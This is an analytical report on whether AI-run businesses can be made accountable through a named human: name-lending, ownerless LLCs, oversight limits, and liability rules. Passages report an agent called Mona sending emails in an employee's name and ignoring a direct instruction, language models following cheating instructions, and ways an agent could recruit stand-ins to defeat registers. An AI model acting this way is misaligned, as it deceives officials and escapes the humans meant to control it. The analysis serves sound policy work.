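A proper experiment would give the same agent to many similar businesses and randomly choose which ones had a named human with real powers. Outbreaks would be too rare to be the main measure. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the outbreak rate from 4 to 2 per cent a year, researchers would need more than 1,100 restaurants in each group for a full year. With only a few dozen AI-run shops, they would have to count more common failures, such as warm refrigerators, ignored complaints from staff and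 false statements on official forms.

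## Can an AI-run business get a name without a responsible person behind it?

The studies of restaurants and care homes recorded whether a business had filled a required post, but not whether the person in it did the job or only lent a name. People have lent their names to ordinary businesses for decades, usually for a fee, and an AI-run business could pay them to do the same. Its owner might also try to do without a human by setting up a company that has no members and is controlled by software.

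### Names for rent in human-run trades

A California building firm can get a contractor's licence through one experienced person, its "qualifying individual", who must supervise the firm's work. An employee in this role must normally work there at least 32 hours a week. Some qualifying individuals take a fee without doing the work. Florida has a similar rule, and one of its appeal courts explained in *Alles v. Department of Professional Regulation* (1982) that without a duty to supervise, a contractor could simply rent the licence to the company.

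A California contractor who qualifies a firm without supervising it risks up to six months in jail and a $5,000 fine. The firm can lose much more, because customers can sue an unlicensed contractor to recover everything they have paid.

New York lets only doctors own a medical practice. In *State Farm v. Mallela* (2005), State Farm alleged that investors had paid doctors for the use of their names on clinics' incorporation papers. It said the investors then ran the clinics and took the profits through management companies that charged inflated fees. The state's highest court held that insurers could refuse to pay clinics set up this way, even if the patients had received proper treatment.

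Florida requires many clinics to appoint a medical director, who must systematically review the clinic's bills. The insurer Allstate sued several clinics and the doctor who served as their medical director, arguing that she had not done the reviews. A jury sided with Allstate, and a federal appeals court upheld the result in *Allstate v. Vizcay* (2016).

In China, the practice is common enough among pharmacists to have a name, *guazheng* ("hanging a certificate"). In March 2019, the state broadcaster showed pharmacies in Chongqing selling prescription drugs while their registered pharmacists were absent. The national drug regulator began a six-month campaign and told local authorities to cancel the registration of pharmacists who did not actually work where they were registered.

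Company directors have lent their names on the largest scale. In *Official Receiver v Vass* (1999), an English court disqualified a resident of Sark, a small island in the English Channel, who had been a director of more than 1,300 companies. If he had held all the posts at once and worked full time, he could have spent little more than an hour a year on each company.

Courts do not always make nominal directors pay. Two directors of the Weavering hedge fund in the Cayman Islands, the fund manager's brother and stepfather, signed the documents they were given and supervised almost nothing. After the fund collapsed, a judge ordered each of them in 2011 to pay $111 million. An appeal court overturned the orders in 2015 because the fund's rules protected directors who were merely negligent.

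### Thirty seconds a signature

Done, a Californian company that sold online treatment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, comes closer to an AI-run business. Patients paid a monthly fee. When one wanted more Adderall, a stimulant, the software automatically sent a clinician a refill request to approve. According to the IRS's *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced* (2026), Done paid up to $60,000 a month to clinicians who signed a prescription every 30 seconds. Some patients went years without seeing a clinician, and clinicians kept authorising refills for some who had died.

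David Brody, Done's clinical president, prescribed stimulants to 6,559 patients without examining them or reading their records. At 30 seconds each, writing one prescription per patient would have taken him about 55 hours. Brody received two years in prison in July 2026, and Done's founder, Ruthia He, received six. Each must also pay a $1 million fine.

Prosecutors had to prove conspiracies to distribute controlled drugs and to defraud insurers, and neither defendant was convicted of lending a name. Prosecutors relied partly on what the two had said to each other and to staff. Brody had told the founder that his dream job would let him earn money without seeing or talking to patients. The founder had told worried staff that the first of them to get arrested would receive a luxury car.

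If an AI agent had designed the refill system to keep subscribers, Brody's signatures would still have been strong evidence against him. Proving the founder's intent would have been harder, because a founder who had only told the agent to increase subscriptions could have claimed not to know how it was doing so.

### Why lending a name can pay

People take the risk because the fee can exceed the expected loss. In an invented example, a shop pays a pharmacist 12,000 a year for the use of their name. Each year there is a 2 per cent chance that the regulator finds out and takes away the pharmacist's licence, which is worth 300,000 to them in future earnings. The expected loss is 6,000 a year, half the fee. The chance of detection would have to double to 4 per cent before the arrangement stopped being profitable.

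Holding more posts is more profitable for the pharmacist. Ten posts bring in 120,000 a year, but the pharmacist can lose the licence only once. If detection at each shop is independent, the chance of losing the licence is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent, and the expected loss is about 55,000.

| Posts | Fees in a year | Chance of losing the licence | Expected loss | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
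| 1 | 12,000 | 2% | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 10 | 120,000 | 18% | 55,000 | 65,000 |
| 30 | 360,000 | 45% | 136,000 | 224,000 |

With 30 posts, the pharmacist earns more in fees in one year than the licence is worth, so they would profit even if they were certain to lose the licence at the end of the year.

The independence assumption understates the pharmacist's risk of being caught, because a regulator with a searchable register can look for names that appear ten times, and one inspection can lead to the other nine shops. The yearly chance of catching somebody with ten posts has to exceed 40 per cent before lending a name becomes unprofitable, which is high for random inspections but not for a database search. The search works best where the law limits the number of posts, as it does for pharmacists in California. An outside PRRC for medical devices may lawfully have many clients, so a long client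 list doesn't show that the person is only lending their name.

The value of the licence also varies by person. A pharmacist who plans to retire next year might value it at only 20,000, which would cut the expected loss from one post to 400, so owners who want a cheap name have reason to look for people near retirement. The example leaves out prison and lawsuits, and a real chance of either would deter most people. But the California fine of $5,000 would barely change the result.

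### What an AI agent changes

Lending a name used to take some work, because somebody had to write the procedures, keep the records and answer the regulator's letters. An AI agent can do all of this in the named person's name, leaving them only the identity check and an occasional phone call. One person could then hold many more posts without the paperwork showing any neglect. They might not even know what had been sent in their name, since Mona reportedly sent emails in an employee's name.

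An agent could also defeat the database search. Suppose an owner has 50 shops and the agent recruits a different retired pharmacist for each, so no name appears twice. At the same invented 2 per cent chance of detection, one pharmacist a year loses their licence on average. The agent can easily replace that person by advertising again, and the owner, who benefits from all 50 arrangements, may lose very little.

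AI agents can already hire people through websites, but there is little sign that these sites could supply a pharmacist. The best known, RentAHuman, opened in February 2026 and soon claimed more than 500,000 registered workers. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 of its listings that month. About a third came through channels built for software, but people can use those channels too, so this does not prove that an AI wrote them. The median pay was $25.

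Some listings offered money for the use of an identity. Four were for people to represent somebody else, and the most explicit offered $60 an hour for attending job interviews and daily meetings under another person's profile. Others offered a few dollars in cryptocurrency to anyone who registered with an exchange and passed its identity check. None was for a regulated post, but they show that people will advertise openly for a stand-in.

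Workers had almost no way to tell who was hiring. The site labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all those posted through the software channels. Labels were more varied by 31 May, when YeckehZaare (2026) collected 779 tasks from RentAHuman and a much smaller rival for *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*. Of these, 72 had a label naming an agent or bot, and those 72 came from only 20 account names. About 31 per cent of all the tasks asked workers for some proof of identity.

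Much of this work never happens. Mehta and Deshkumar found that requesters had filled fewer than 3 per cent of the places on offer, and more than half of the tasks in YeckehZaare's collection had already been cancelled. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter describes earning nothing. An agent looking for a pharmacist would probably do better on an ordinary job site, where Mona found its baristas.

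### A company with no humans in it

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that US law already allows a company with no human owner or manager. He uses the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members. They can set most of its internal rules in a private contract called the operating agreement. He first made the argument in 2014, and Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps:

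1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software and its equipment to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, so the LLC has no members.

The LLC is still a legal person. The software gains no rights of its own, but the operating agreement gives its decisions legal effect. The software could, for example, run a chain of vending machines by paying people to install and fill them.

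The lawyer Matthew Scherer objects to the last step. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", and he argues that courts would let an LLC without members survive only briefly. Bayern replies that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute describes situations in which an LLC outlives its last member. Virginia's statute sets no default deadline for replacing that member. But a rule that allows time to replace a member is weak support for running an LLC permanently without one.

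Bayern has two other designs that avoid this dispute. In one, the founder sets up two LLCs, makes each the only member of the other, and then leaves both. Each LLC still has a member, as the statute requires, but neither has a human member.

The other design keeps human members, but only as nominal holders with no power. The founder pays 1,000 strangers a small sum to join and requires 990 of them to agree before anything can change. Twenty promise in advance to vote against every proposal, so no more than 980 can ever agree. *Algorithms as Legal Entities* makes a similar point about the people who would sign contracts for an LLC controlled by software: "The humans have become the gimmick." The comparison is to an investment firm that once gave a piece of software a seat on its board as a gimmick.

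### LoPucki's warning and the replies

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) doubts that the statutes allow an LLC without members but accepts that the pair of LLCs would work. He warns that companies controlled solely by software would do best at crime, because they are harder to catch than people and impossible to imprison. The software could also trade under the company's identity, so customers and banks might never discover that no human was in charge.

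LoPucki thinks governments would struggle to stop AI from running companies with no human in control. Most US states did not ask who owned a company when it formed, so they could not tell which ones had human controllers. States also compete for the fees companies pay, which supplied more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in 2005. If one state banned companies without human controllers, they could move to another and keep trading in the first.

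The article considered it unlikely that Congress would pass a bill requiring companies to identify their owners to the federal government. Congress did pass such a law in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, the ones relevant here.

Bayern agrees that these companies would be hard to prevent. In Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), he adds that new statutes in Vermont and Wyoming come close to protecting them, but points out that such companies remain subject to every law that applies to other companies. That is a good reply for regulated trades. An LLC without members that wanted to open a pharmacy in Ohio, for example, would still have to name a pharmacist. But the reply is weak when the company is an online business that needs no licence.

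Leibo and colleagues suggest acting against the software itself, as maritime law does with ships. When a ship causes damage and its owner is out of reach, a court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the victims. A court could similarly seize an ownerless agent's money or shut down its software. The victims might get paid if the court could reach the money, but there would still be nobody to explain what had happened.

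Arbel and co-authors (2026) propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run, so that every action can be traced to a human owner. They expect the AIs to respond to the threat of liability because the AIs would protect company resources they need for their own goals. Nobody has tested this prediction. The owner could also be a passive investor who knows as little about the business as the doctors in New York knew about their clinics.

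### Britain requires a human director

The *Companies Act 2006* blocks Bayern's designs for companies formed in Britain because section 155 requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person. Another company can be a director, but not the only one, according to the Act's official notes. In 2015, Parliament voted to require all directors to be human, with some exceptions. Ministers then repeatedly delayed the change, as Browne Jacobson's *Prohibition on corporate directors* describes, and section 155 still applies.

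Since 18 November 2025, new directors have also had to prove their identity, through a government login or a registered agent such as an accountant. Existing directors had up to a year to do so. People who ultimately control a company must verify their identity too. Anyone who acts as a director without verification commits an offence, according to Linklaters' *Compulsory identity verification rollout to begin on 18 November 2025*. An unverified director's decisions remain valid, which protects customers and suppliers who had no reason to check.

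Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, reports that 88.1 per cent of companies had met the requirements by 11 November. Young (2026), in *Three directors fined in first identity verification prosecutions*, reports that the first prosecutions came in September and ended in fines for three directors.

These checks make it much harder for an AI agent to invent a director, but they cannot show whether a real director takes any part in running the company. For example, a retired accountant who lends their name to 40 companies can verify their identity in an afternoon. The government has also been slower to check the people who file companies' documents, and Knights' *Companies House extends the deadline for compulsory ID checks* explains that the government postponed those checks until at least November 2026.

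The accountant would still break the law by doing whatever an AI agent recommended, because a director must exercise independent judgement and reasonable care. British law also puts some duties on a "shadow director", a person whose instructions the directors usually follow. An AI agent cannot be one because it is not a person, but the owner who gives the agent its goals might be. A court would have to decide whether acting on the agent's recommendations counts as following the owner's instructions.

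### American laws against AI personhood

Delaware requires the directors of a corporation to be natural persons but has no such rule for the managers of an LLC. Most of the AI laws that states have recently passed deal with a different question, whether an AI can be a legal person. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned legal personhood for AI, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Lawmakers in 12 states have introduced such bills since 2022. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

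These bans have little effect on Bayern's argument, because in his designs the company is the legal person and the software is its property. AI Frontiers notes that the laws do not address whether AI can run a corporation. Oklahoma's bill would expressly preserve the status of existing companies, according to the summary on BillTrack50.

Two bills with almost the same wording, one in the Ohio Legislature and one in the Missouri Senate, go further. As introduced, they would stop an AI system from serving as an officer, director or manager. An owner could get round this by formally appointing a person who approved whatever the AI proposed. Delaware's draft law on AI-managed companies would at least show the regulator who was making the decisions.

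A ban in one state also has limited effect, because US courts normally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs. An owner in Ohio could therefore set up an LLC in Wyoming. Ohio can still control who may run a pharmacy in Ohio, because that depends on the pharmacy licence, not on where the company was formed.

### Which routes are open

The table applies these rules to the ways in which an AI-run business might get a name.

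| Route | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| An AI agent as pharmacist-in-charge, Qualified Person or UK senior manager | Closed, because only a human can hold the post |
| An AI agent as the only director of a British company or a Delaware corporation | Closed, because the law requires a human director |
| An invented human director | Illegal; identity checks make it difficult in Britain |
| A licensed professional who lends a name | Illegal in most regulated trades, but ends in a nominal holder if nobody checks |
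| A verified director who follows the agent's instructions | The appointment is lawful, the conduct breaks the director's duties, and the result is a nominal holder |
| A US LLC with no members | Open to dispute, and no court has settled it |
| Two US LLCs that own each other | Probably open in some states |
| An LLC with a passive human owner, run by an AI agent | Open in most states |

The last three routes give the business a company name but do not satisfy a rule that requires a human. They would be enough for an online shop that needs no licence. A café in Stockholm falls between these cases, because its company would still need a human board. An owner who wanted no human responsible for the café would have to find somebody willing to sit on the board and leave the food to the agent.

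## Can the named human control the AI, and is it fair to punish them if not?

A named human who is real, qualified and willing may still have too little time to control an AI agent. Suppose an agent runs a chain of cafés and makes 2,000 decisions a day about orders, shifts, refunds and complaints, and the named human has to approve each one. In an eight-hour day without breaks, they would have 14.4 seconds per decision, about half the 30 seconds that the clinicians at Done took to sign each prescription.

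If a proper check takes three minutes, one person can check 160 decisions in an eight-hour day, or 8 per cent of the agent's 2,000. If 1 per cent of the agent's decisions are wrong, it makes 20 mistakes a day, and a random 8 per cent sample would include one or two of them on average. Checking every decision would take 13 full-time reviewers, who might cost more than the managers the agent replaced.

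A more accurate agent makes fewer mistakes, but the reviewer is more likely to miss each one. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched images of overlapping objects for a target, much as airport staff screen luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

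### Do people catch an AI's mistakes?

Doctors with far more time than the café reviewer also miss an AI's mistakes. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each had 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, about 50 times as long per case as the café reviewer, and could consult advice from the language model GPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the others. The average includes three cases with sound advice, so the drop on the flawed cases was probably about twice as large.

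Experienced professionals are less likely to be misled by a wrong AI suggestion, but they still often are. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 per cent of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got only 20 per cent right and the most experienced 45 per cent. A rule requiring a qualified person would therefore have prevented some of the errors, but many would have remained.

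*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, a human working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The pair tended to do better than either alone when the human was better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. If that pattern holds, a human check on routine decisions becomes less useful as models improve, and may introduce mistakes.

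These experiments covered single decisions in which the AI gave advice and the human responded immediately. None involved someone who had supervised an agent for months, learned how it tends to behave and could change what it was allowed to do.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Rules that require human oversight may do harm if they persuade people that a faulty system is safe. Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stressed that a human keeps discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". An official who approves everything without reading it can satisfy the literal terms of a ban on solely automated decisions.

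Under the stricter policies, the reviewer is supposed to disagree with the software when necessary, understand how it works and avoid relying on it too much. Green argues that research gives little support for any of these expectations. American judges can already overrule software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, but they often do so to detain people it recommended releasing. Explaining software's reasoning can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces over-reliance but does not remove it.

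The promise of a human check can nevertheless get a doubtful system approved. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider a defendant's risk score at sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and in that case it needs to be reliable.

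The check also gives managers somebody to blame. Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a facial recognition system matched his face to a suspect's. The companies that supplied the technology and the police chief all blamed the investigators, and the chief said that the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. In Green's view, the people who chose to buy and use such a system were more responsible than the detective.

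The same false comfort could help an AI-run pharmacy get licensed. A board that would never license an AI agent alone might accept one with a pharmacist-in-charge, without asking whether that pharmacist could detect the agent's mistakes. After an accident, the board and the owner could both blame the pharmacist.

### What oversight can still do

Green defines oversight as human judgement at the moment when an algorithm produces a particular decision, so the argument does not cover every kind of human control. A California pharmacist-in-charge who sets the number of technicians and a German technical supervisor who switches off a defective minibus both control the conditions in which the system works. Experiments on people who accept or reject single recommendations do not test how well the pharmacist or the supervisor does this.

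A human may also have information that the AI lacks. The barista in Stockholm could notice that the sandwiches were going bad without being better than Mona at analysing sales. Green mentions a study of child-protection staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and accepts that better design could improve oversight. One promising method is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's.

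This reply does not justify a rule that merely assigns a human to review a queue of 2,000 decisions. Green proposes that, before using an algorithm, an agency should have to obtain public approval and produce evidence that its overseers can do the job. The same requirements would be reasonable for a café owner or a bank. Either could test the named human with planted errors, as a medicine factory could test its reviewers.

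### When the owner asks only for profit

The named human's task also depends on what the owner has asked the agent to do. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested how people give instructions when they can earn more by cheating. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. Honest reporting would earn 35 cents on average, while reporting a six every time would earn 60.

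Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had to delegate the reports to a machine, and the researchers varied how these participants could instruct it. A second experiment let people choose whether to delegate, and about half delegated. The two experiments, with 1,398 participants in total, gave almost the same results.

| How the participant reported or gave instructions | Share who were honest |
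|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | About 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People were more willing to cheat when they did not have to describe the cheating. Writing "if the roll is a one, report a six" makes the intent hard to deny, whereas a person who turns a dial towards profit can leave the machine to work out the lie. The stakes were only a few cents, and the dial offered profit as an obvious choice, so the result does not show that 85 per cent of business owners would commit fraud. The large differences between the methods are still good evidence that the form of an instruction affects how honest people are.

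Köbis and colleagues also asked people to write instructions for human and machine agents in ordinary language. About a quarter asked for some cheating, at about the same rate for both kinds of agent. In another experiment, participants had to declare income subject to a 35 per cent tax, which went to the Red Cross. They intended machine agents to declare 83 per cent of the income and human agents 85 per cent.

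Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, although they would have earned more by complying. The language models carried out about 95 per cent of them in the die game and 60 per cent in the tax game. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and Claude Fable 5.2's refusal to enter a false birth date suggests that some newer ones are stricter. The finding about the people who gave the instructions depends much less on the model.

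Telling an agent only to make as much money as possible is similar to using the dial. The owner never has to ask it to falsify a birth date or withhold a refund, and may sincerely believe they wanted neither. A human manager given the same instruction might refuse to go that far or ask what the owner meant. If the agent does neither, the named human has to find the misconduct afterwards among thousands of ordinary decisions.

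The most effective safeguard in the experiments was an explicit ban on misreporting the particular result, added to the end of the user's instructions, which worked better than a general reminder about honesty. A café would need similarly specific bans, such as "never write to an official under an employee's name". Somebody has to think of each ban beforehand, and an agent may ignore even a direct instruction, as Mona did by sending a second email in an employee's name.

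### The nearest human takes the blame

When an automated system fails, people often blame the last human who touched it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls that human a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The human operator had little control over the technology but takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One example is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and drained cooling water from the reactor. The control room had no direct display of the water level, and the operators, misled by other readings, shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored persistent trouble with the plant's filters and designers had left out the water-level display.

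Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched off, leaving the pilots in control. They responded wrongly, and all 228 people on board died within five minutes. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, so they had little practice for such an emergency. Airbus knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts, but not yet on this plane. Elish notes that US aviation rules still make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft, however much of the flight the software controls.

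Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of faulty software. The operators could not see that anything was wrong, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the press covered the case. Elish concludes that operators are most at risk of blame immediately after a highly publicised accident. The article examines a few chosen cases without measuring how often blame is misplaced, and it concerns public opinion more than legal liability.

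### Who paid for the crash in Tempe

The 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, fits this idea only partly. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down for most of the last six seconds. Police believed she was watching a television programme on her phone. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it while she checked work messages.

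The car's software had also failed. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to turn off whenever the car drove itself, and had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.

In its 2019 final report, the National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising drivers weakly and failing to address complacency, the well-known tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

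Prosecutors charged only the driver, Vasquez. One Arizona prosecutor decided in March 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. Another charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family.

Vasquez had a brake pedal and would probably have avoided or softened the crash if she had been watching the road. That makes her easier to blame than the operators at Three Mile Island, who were watching their instruments but misread them. But Uber chose the software, disabled the car's automatic emergency braking and assigned only one person to the car, knowing that people lose concentration in such jobs. Her conviction was less unfair than the failure to charge anyone who made those choices.

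### When the law blames the boss

The American "responsible corporate officer" rule would shift punishment higher up the company. It lets a court convict an executive of a minor crime that the company committed, even if the executive did not know about it. The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and applies mainly to food, medicines and similar products.

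Joseph Dotterweich ran Buffalo Pharmacal, a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some of the drugs were mislabelled and one was adulterated. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the law did not require "awareness of some wrongdoing" from someone with a responsible relation to a public danger. The Court accepted that the rule could be harsh, but reasoned that he could at least find out what he was selling, whereas the public was helpless. Justice Murphy dissented, arguing that guilt is personal and that there was no evidence Dotterweich was personally guilty.

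In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court set out what such an executive must do. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about signs of rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse. Inspectors found similar conditions in Baltimore in 1971, and still found evidence of rodents there in March 1972. Park said he had given the job to dependable subordinates. The jury convicted him on five counts, and he was fined $50 for each.

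The U.S. Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction. It held that an executive with the relevant authority must look for and correct violations and, above all, set up measures to prevent them. Park could not rely on his subordinates because the Philadelphia letter had warned him that his system was failing.

However, a defendant can argue that they were "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation. They must produce some evidence of this, and the prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant had that power.

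### Prison for contaminated eggs

A fine of $50 a count is mild for a crime that requires no knowledge, but the same offence can carry up to a year in prison. The most important test came after a 2010 salmonella outbreak that may have made 56,000 Americans ill. Investigators traced it to Quality Egg, an Iowa company that Jack DeCoster owned and his son Peter helped run. Both men pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers, and a judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

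The DeCosters, father and son, argued that the Constitution did not allow prison because they had not known that the eggs were contaminated. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this by two votes to one in *United States of America v. Austin DeCoster* (2016). The two men had known about repeated positive tests in their barns, but before July 2010 the company had tested its eggs only once, with a negative result, and had kept none off the market. Inspectors had found rodents in the buildings and manure piled to the rafters. The court held that the men were going to prison for their own negligence, not for what their employees had done.

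That distinction limits the ruling. According to Bloomberg BNA, the judge who supplied the second vote wrote that imprisonment based on vicarious liability (liability for somebody else's conduct) "would raise serious due process concerns". Barnes & Thornburg's *Prison sentence for responsible corporate actors upheld*, a law firm's analysis, concludes that all three judges seemed to agree. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *United States v. DeCoster* summarises the business lobby's argument that the Supreme Court has approved fines without fault but never prison.

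The Supreme Court declined to hear the DeCosters' appeal in 2017, so it has not settled the question. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order describing criminal enforcement of strict-liability regulatory offences as "generally disfavored". The order did not change the food and drug statute, but prosecutors may bring fewer such cases.

### A manager with an off switch and no reason to use it

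Suppose an AI agent runs an American food warehouse, and the owner has named a human manager who can switch the agent off at any time. To save money, the agent replaces the pest-control firm, which visits weekly, with one that visits monthly. The manager's screen still shows "pest control: active". Two months later, inspectors find mouse droppings in the flour.

The manager would struggle to claim they were powerless, because they had an off switch. Having had no reason to use it would not qualify them for the defence, which covers only people who could not have acted. On a strict reading of *Park*, the American manager could be convicted even though every report looked normal. A British bank manager in the same position could argue that they had taken "reasonable steps".

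Prison would be unlikely, because this manager had no earlier warning, whereas the DeCosters had several. A careful prosecutor might not bring the case. But the manager would depend on the prosecutor's restraint, and an owner could make any employee easier to convict by giving them a switch.

A remark in *Park* suggests a fairer way to judge the manager. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that even if no president could control daily conditions in 874 shops, he could still prevent basic sanitary failures in 16 warehouses. Likewise, nobody can properly review 2,000 decisions a day, but the manager could have barred the agent from changing pest control without approval, or counted the mouse traps once a week. It would be unfair to punish the manager for failing to press the switch, but much fairer to punish them for running a food warehouse with no way to learn that they needed to press it.

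That judgement still depends on whether the manager had the authority to add the bar or order the count. If the owner had refused both, the owner would be the better defendant.

### Careful candidates and reckless ones

Supporters of strict liability argue that it makes people insist on control before they accept a post. The U.S. Supreme Court defended its demanding standard partly by noting that executives "voluntarily assume positions of authority". Opponents worry that careful people will refuse such posts and leave them to the reckless.

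Strict liability, which punishes the named human even without fault, can make a business safer. Suppose a conviction would cost the named manager of a warehouse run by an AI agent 400,000 in lost earnings. Without good controls on the agent, the chance of a conviction is 5 per cent a year, an expected loss of 20,000. Controls that cost the owner 10,000 a year cut the chance to 0.5 per cent and the expected loss to 2,000. A careful candidate for the job will ask for either 20,000 in extra pay or the controls plus 2,000 in extra pay. The second option costs the owner 12,000 instead of 20,000, so the owner has a reason to install the controls.

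Suppose another candidate wrongly believes the risk without controls is only 0.5 per cent. They will take the job for an extra 2,000, and the owner saves 10,000 by hiring them and leaving the agent uncontrolled. A regulator that vets candidates may screen out some of these people, but a criminal record check does not detect overconfidence.

The outcome changes if the company also has to pay. In this example, the controls prevent 4.5 violations in every hundred years of operation, so they are worth buying, whoever holds the post, once a violation costs the company more than about 222,000. A large penalty on the company therefore gives the owner a reason to want a careful manager, while a penalty on the manager alone may not.

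There is little direct evidence on which effect is larger. Firms told HM Treasury that personal accountability put off some foreign candidates for British financial posts, but Britain holds people liable only if they were at fault. California's pharmacies still find people to serve as pharmacist-in-charge, even though the role makes them strictly liable for missing stock, but that doesn't show who turned the job down.

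Careful people can more easily accept a rule based on fault, because they can protect themselves by doing the job well. The rule's weakness is that when an AI agent does harm that nobody could have foreseen, the named human would rightly escape punishment, and everybody else might too. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's view that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can see how the system works.

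Strict liability therefore makes more sense for the company than for the named human. The company receives the profit, chooses the agent and can insure itself against accidents. The named human should face a fine, a ban or prison only for failing to use powers they really had, including the power to refuse the post. Strict liability is still reasonable for simple duties entirely within their control, such as keeping the agent's log or testing the off switch every month, because a careful person can be almost certain of meeting them.

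## What would make the requirement work when an AI runs the business?

If a named human should be punished only for failing to use real powers, lawmakers first have to give that person those powers. Most of the useful powers already exist in one trade or another, but hardly any job combines them.

### Powers borrowed from other trades

The table lists seven rules that lawmakers could apply to the person named for an AI-run business.

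| Rule | Who has it or proposes it | Failure it addresses | Main cost | How an owner could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity at filing | British company directors | An invented person | Time, and trouble for people without documents | Pay a real person to lend a name |
| Cap on posts per person | Texas and California pharmacies | One person spread over many shops | More salaries | Pay a different person for each shop |
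| Stop power that the AI cannot override | German technical supervisors | A name without power | Lost sales, and staff who can take over | Threaten whoever uses it |
| Full access to logs | Reed and colleagues | Power without knowledge | Hours of checking, and privacy safeguards | Supply more material than anyone can read |
| Duty to report, then resign | California pharmacists must report; British auditors must explain why they leave | A worried person who keeps quiet | False alarms for the regulator | Appoint someone who worries less |
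| Protection from dismissal | EU medical device law | Fear of the owner | Poor performers are harder to remove | Let a contract lapse |
| Suspension when the post is vacant | German driverless fleets | Nobody in the post | Closure, which can hurt customers | Keep a stand-in ready |

Proof of identity and a cap on posts work best with a searchable register, but neither makes the named person do anything after signing.

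The named person has to be able to stop the agent without its cooperation, because an agent can ignore an order to stop, as Mona did. That person should be able to cancel the agent's passwords and cut off its access to the bank, email and ordering systems. This is possible only if somebody other than the agent administers those accounts.

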